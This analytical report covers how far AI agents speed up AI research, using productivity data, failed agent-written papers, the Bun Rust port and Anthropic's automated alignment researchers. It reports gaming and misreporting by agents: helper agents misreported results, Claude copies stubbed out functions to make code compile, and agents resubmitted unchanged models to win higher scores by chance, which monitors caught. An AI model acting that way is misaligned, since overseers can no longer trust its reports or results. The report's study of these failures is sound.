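Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data, but two values half a year apart are a poor basis for such a forecast. An S-shaped curve, which researchers often use to model the spread of a technology, would reach 50 percent in October 2026 if drawn through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. But the people METR interviewed between August and October still described AI mainly as an assistant.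 Perhaps the rise has slowed, or Claude can lead many small projects without making the contributions that matter most.

### Fast progress with agents that often fail

At OpenAI, agents working alone fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's agents may well be about as reliable on similar work, yet METR thinks they have helped to nearly double the company's pace. Both can be true if researchers still get some value from the agents' failed attempts.

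Take a task that would take a researcher three hours. Instructing the agent and checking its result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does something else while it runs. When the agent fails, the researcher may have to start from nothing, or may be able to repair the work. In METR's August 2025 test, repairing a failed run took about 60 percent as long as doing the task by hand. The table shows how much faster the researcher would complete such tasks on average:

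| | Agent succeeds alone 23% of the time | Agent succeeds alone 46% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failed work is useless | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Failed work can be repaired in 60% of the time | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |

In this example, repairing failed work helps more than doubling the agent's success rate would. The 60 percent figure comes from an older model and small software tasks. On a research project, a failed run might contain a wrong assumption that takes longer to find than doing the whole task by hand. The researcher would then be better off discarding the run.

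OpenAI's researchers seem to find their unreliable agents valuable. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in a poll preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the agents would make each remaining person at least 1.7 times as productive. However, the question was hypothetical, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

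Part of the value may also come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. Researchers at OpenAI ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month since records began in January 2025, although the company's computing power also grew. According to TechRadar, coding agents cut the time to test some experimental tools from several days to one day. A researcher who can try five ideas instead of one may make faster progress even if agents spoil two of the attempts, as long as someone identifies the spoiled ones.

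Agents' work can also improve without a comparable acceleration in benchmark scores. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents working alone doubled on tasks of two to four hours and more than doubled on longer ones. Yet OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch's own data since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks and cover different periods, but the difference is much smaller than the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. New models also take months to train, so gains in the agents' work this autumn may not yet appear in the scores.

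## Case reports of long projects

Three reports from the summer of 2026 describe long projects in enough detail to show who made which decisions, which success rates and productivity estimates don't show. One describes two failed attempts at AI research, another the rewriting of a widely used program, and the third an automated search for better safety training.

### Two research papers that experts rejected

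In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two open research questions. The questions came from researchers who had written papers on them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who supplied the questions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

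One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that developers control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and web access. The researchers gave it no hints about promising approaches.

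People intervened three times, to repair a fault in the scaffold, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did all the engineering needed for the research. One worked out why four rented machines kept crashing, and the main agent caught all five cases in which helper agents misreported results. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

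The reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that none could work. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, criticised the agent for picking the paper's five main traits by hand. The agent had also measured the traits mainly by counting words typical of each one, after training the model on text full of such words.

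Both projects went wrong early. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but after five hours it had a basic positive result from the first method and dropped the other two. The detector agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and kept to its negative conclusion for the remaining 100 or so hours. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this by requiring 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but a helper agent could waive the rule.

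The agents started in a reasonable direction, since both reviewers said the starting ideas resembled their own. The agents were worse at judging when to stop. They abandoned ideas after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

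The agents recovered from technical faults but not from flaws in the research design. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the project needed better data or a fresh start. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

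The requirement to produce a paper complicates this diagnosis, because the agents could not choose to abandon the project. The study's co-authors also disagree about whether the root cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or premature commitment to one idea.

Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether a person could have rescued the projects. Someone who read the detector agent's log after 14 hours might have told it to repeat its tests on larger, real datasets. Giving that advice would have taken minutes, but the AI reviewers had already made similar criticisms without effect. They had listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. An expert could have ranked the criticisms, but perhaps only after spending months on the question, as the reviewers had.

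A second attempt at the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, made the opposite mistake with money. The agent spent nearly all of its $3,000 budget trying out ideas, left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, and ran out of money with almost 100 hours remaining. It found a real dataset to test on but still made no new contribution.

The sample is tiny, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But the reviewers' objections were basic, the personality project's logs are public, and models also did badly at judgment tasks in METR's later tests.

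### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved the program from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May.

He chose the goal because Bun kept having memory bugs. Zig programmers release memory by hand, and Bun's code sometimes released it too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors, and Rust releases most memory automatically.

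Sumner also made the two main decisions about the approach. He had Claude translate all 535,496 lines at once, because he had found this better than working piece by piece when he ported an earlier program by hand. He also wanted the Rust code to follow the Zig code as closely as possible, and left improvements for later. The close match made the work easier to check, because a reviewer could treat any difference in behaviour between the two versions as a probable error.

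He first discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 working at once. Typically one copy wrote the code, two looked for mistakes in it and a fourth made the corrections. None of the code worked at first. The workflows then went through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

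Sumner mostly changed the instructions and left the code to Claude. Two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began undoing each other's unsaved work, so he had the instructions forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, the copies replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Each remark corrected many files at once, with little effort from him.

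Sumner could make those remarks only because he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and read their output. He does not say how many hours this took, but ten hours a day would come to about 110. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, to do the port by hand, so at 110 hours it would have taken about a fiftieth of the human time. But nobody would have done it by hand, and he says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

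The workflows split the job into files, compiler errors and failing tests that many copies of Claude could handle in parallel, so the 6,000 hours do not imply that Claude has a time horizon of that length. Some parts of the port were harder to divide. For example, many pieces of the program had circular dependencies, and a separate workflow had to decide where each piece should go before the other workflows could continue.

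### What Bun's tests caught and missed

The existing test suite did most of the checking. It was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version. On one Linux system it makes about 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The 11 days do not include the years of work that went into these tests.

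Sumner decided that the port was finished when every test passed on all six platforms. He confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code. He did not read all million new lines, which would have taken about 210 days at ten lines a minute for eight hours a day. Instead, he read samples alongside the original Zig code and checked that the reviewing copies were catching differences.

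By early July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, one line both checked a condition and updated a list of files to reload. Rust removes checks of that kind from the finished program, so the update disappeared too. In another case, Claude had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

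All 19 faults got past the tests and the AI reviewers, so passing every test was not enough to show the program was ready for users. Sumner considered the merge a commitment to the new version but not a release, and eight weeks later he was still offering it to Bun's users as a test version. During those weeks, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and ran a program that continuously feeds unusual input to Bun and sends the bugs it finds to Claude. People review the fixes. The 11 days do not include this work.

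Some outside evidence supports the claim that the port improved Bun. The software company Prisma ran a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version of Bun passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. In July, the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, a sign that Anthropic's product was already using the new Bun (Willison, 2026).

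Bun 1.4 was the first stable release of Bun in Rust. Its first update, released on 4 September and described in *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), fixed 202 issues. That total does not separate faults caused by the port to Rust from older ones. Bun also reported more than 2,900 fixes between versions 1.3 and 1.4, so 202 is not clearly a bad sign.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers, did much better on a narrower kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), its task was to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

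Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

People had decided almost everything except the method. They chose the ten behaviours, a model with room to improve on each, and three to five benchmarks per behaviour, plus another that the agents never saw. They also set the scoring, the training budget and the rule for when to stop, and they banned training on benchmark data or copying behaviour from a stronger model. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model answers, which came to about 2,000 to 3,000 texts across all the benchmarks.

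The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes on each benchmark:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that is honest in 40 percent of test cases before training and 70 percent after has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The people who chose several different benchmarks therefore contributed to the result before the agents started.

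The best methods closed between 26 percent (agreeing with users) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. They also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The claim that they preserved the models' general abilities is weaker. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check because it reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

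### Why the human ideas are not a fair comparison

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per behaviour. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. If the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score among 150 equally good methods would be about eight points too high.

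Luck cannot explain the whole difference between the human and agent results. On deception, the six human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, and the agents' best method closed 82 percent. That method and the best human idea for deception used the same mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, but the agents had the chance to refine it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen a zero would probably have changed something.

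Cost does not explain the gap either. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, not counting GPUs, while a researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

In a fairer test of human direction, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from whatever the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. This counts against the claim that people are better at setting direction, at least for choosing a method when a score arrives within an hour or so. The agents could read the literature and drop the human idea if something else worked better. The experiment didn't test whether agents could have chosen the ten behaviours or the benchmarks.

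To catch errors and cheating, one copy of Claude reviewed each method's code before training, and monitors read the records afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since Claude confirmed the cases itself.

### Projects with and without an automatic check

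| | Research papers | Bun port | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | The researchers whose questions it used | Sumner | Anthropic's researchers |
| Who chose the approach | Agents | Sumner | Agents |
| Who noticed errors | Agents and AI reviewers; human experts at the end | Compiler, tests and AI reviewers; Sumner for faults in the process | Scoring program and AI monitors |
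| Who decided the work was done | Agents, within a deadline | Sumner, once all tests passed | A rule set in advance |
| Human time | Three interventions, then expert reviews | Three hours of planning, then most of 11 days | Preparing the benchmarks and rules |
| Automatic check of success | None | Test suite | Benchmark scores |

The same model produced the rejected papers and the safety-training methods, and both projects required agents to search the literature, run experiments and interpret the results. The safety-training agents got a score after each attempt and could not raise it by adding caveats. The paper-writing agents got written criticism, which they could answer with more cautious wording. This is probably the main reason for the difference in outcomes, but the safety-training agents also worked in teams, shared their results and needed only half an hour for each training run.

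In both successful projects, people had done much of the checking in advance by writing tests or choosing benchmarks. This preparation is worthwhile when it will be used to check thousands of attempts, as in the Bun port. For a single new question, building a reliable test may take longer than finding the answer.

The three projects also leave out the case that matters most to the argument for assisted value, in which an attentive person guides agents through work that no program can check. The Bun port had both an automatic check and an attentive supervisor, so it can't show how far the agents would have got without him. The safety-training agents had an automatic check but no supervisor steering each run, and the agents that wrote the papers had neither.

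### What chosen cases leave out

Sumner wrote about his own project while working for the company that sells the model he used. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations says that developers there moved ten packages to new languages in a month, and describes two of them. The method is very reliable if they attempted only those ten, but it fails most of the time if they attempted forty and gave up on thirty, and the guide could look the same in either case. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI-written papers accepted at conferences, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

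Other people's retellings add little independent evidence. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's post at length and reports about 1,600 compiler errors, while Sumner reports 16,000.

Researchers can also choose cases that make agents look worse. Kirgis and colleagues picked questions that no program could grade, and say their results may not apply to research that needs less creativity. They don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a known metric.

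A single success shows that something is possible. For example, one engineer and a large number of agents ported Bun, and outsiders have run the result. The success rates that companies report for thousands of tasks have faults, but they at least include the failures.

Estimates of the time saved are weaker still, because nobody ported Bun by hand for comparison. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers misjudged the effect of AI even on two-hour tasks, and an engineer's guess about a year of hypothetical work could be much further off. Sumner's post also omits how many hours he spent watching the workflows and how many comparable projects developers had abandoned, both of which someone planning a similar port would want to know.
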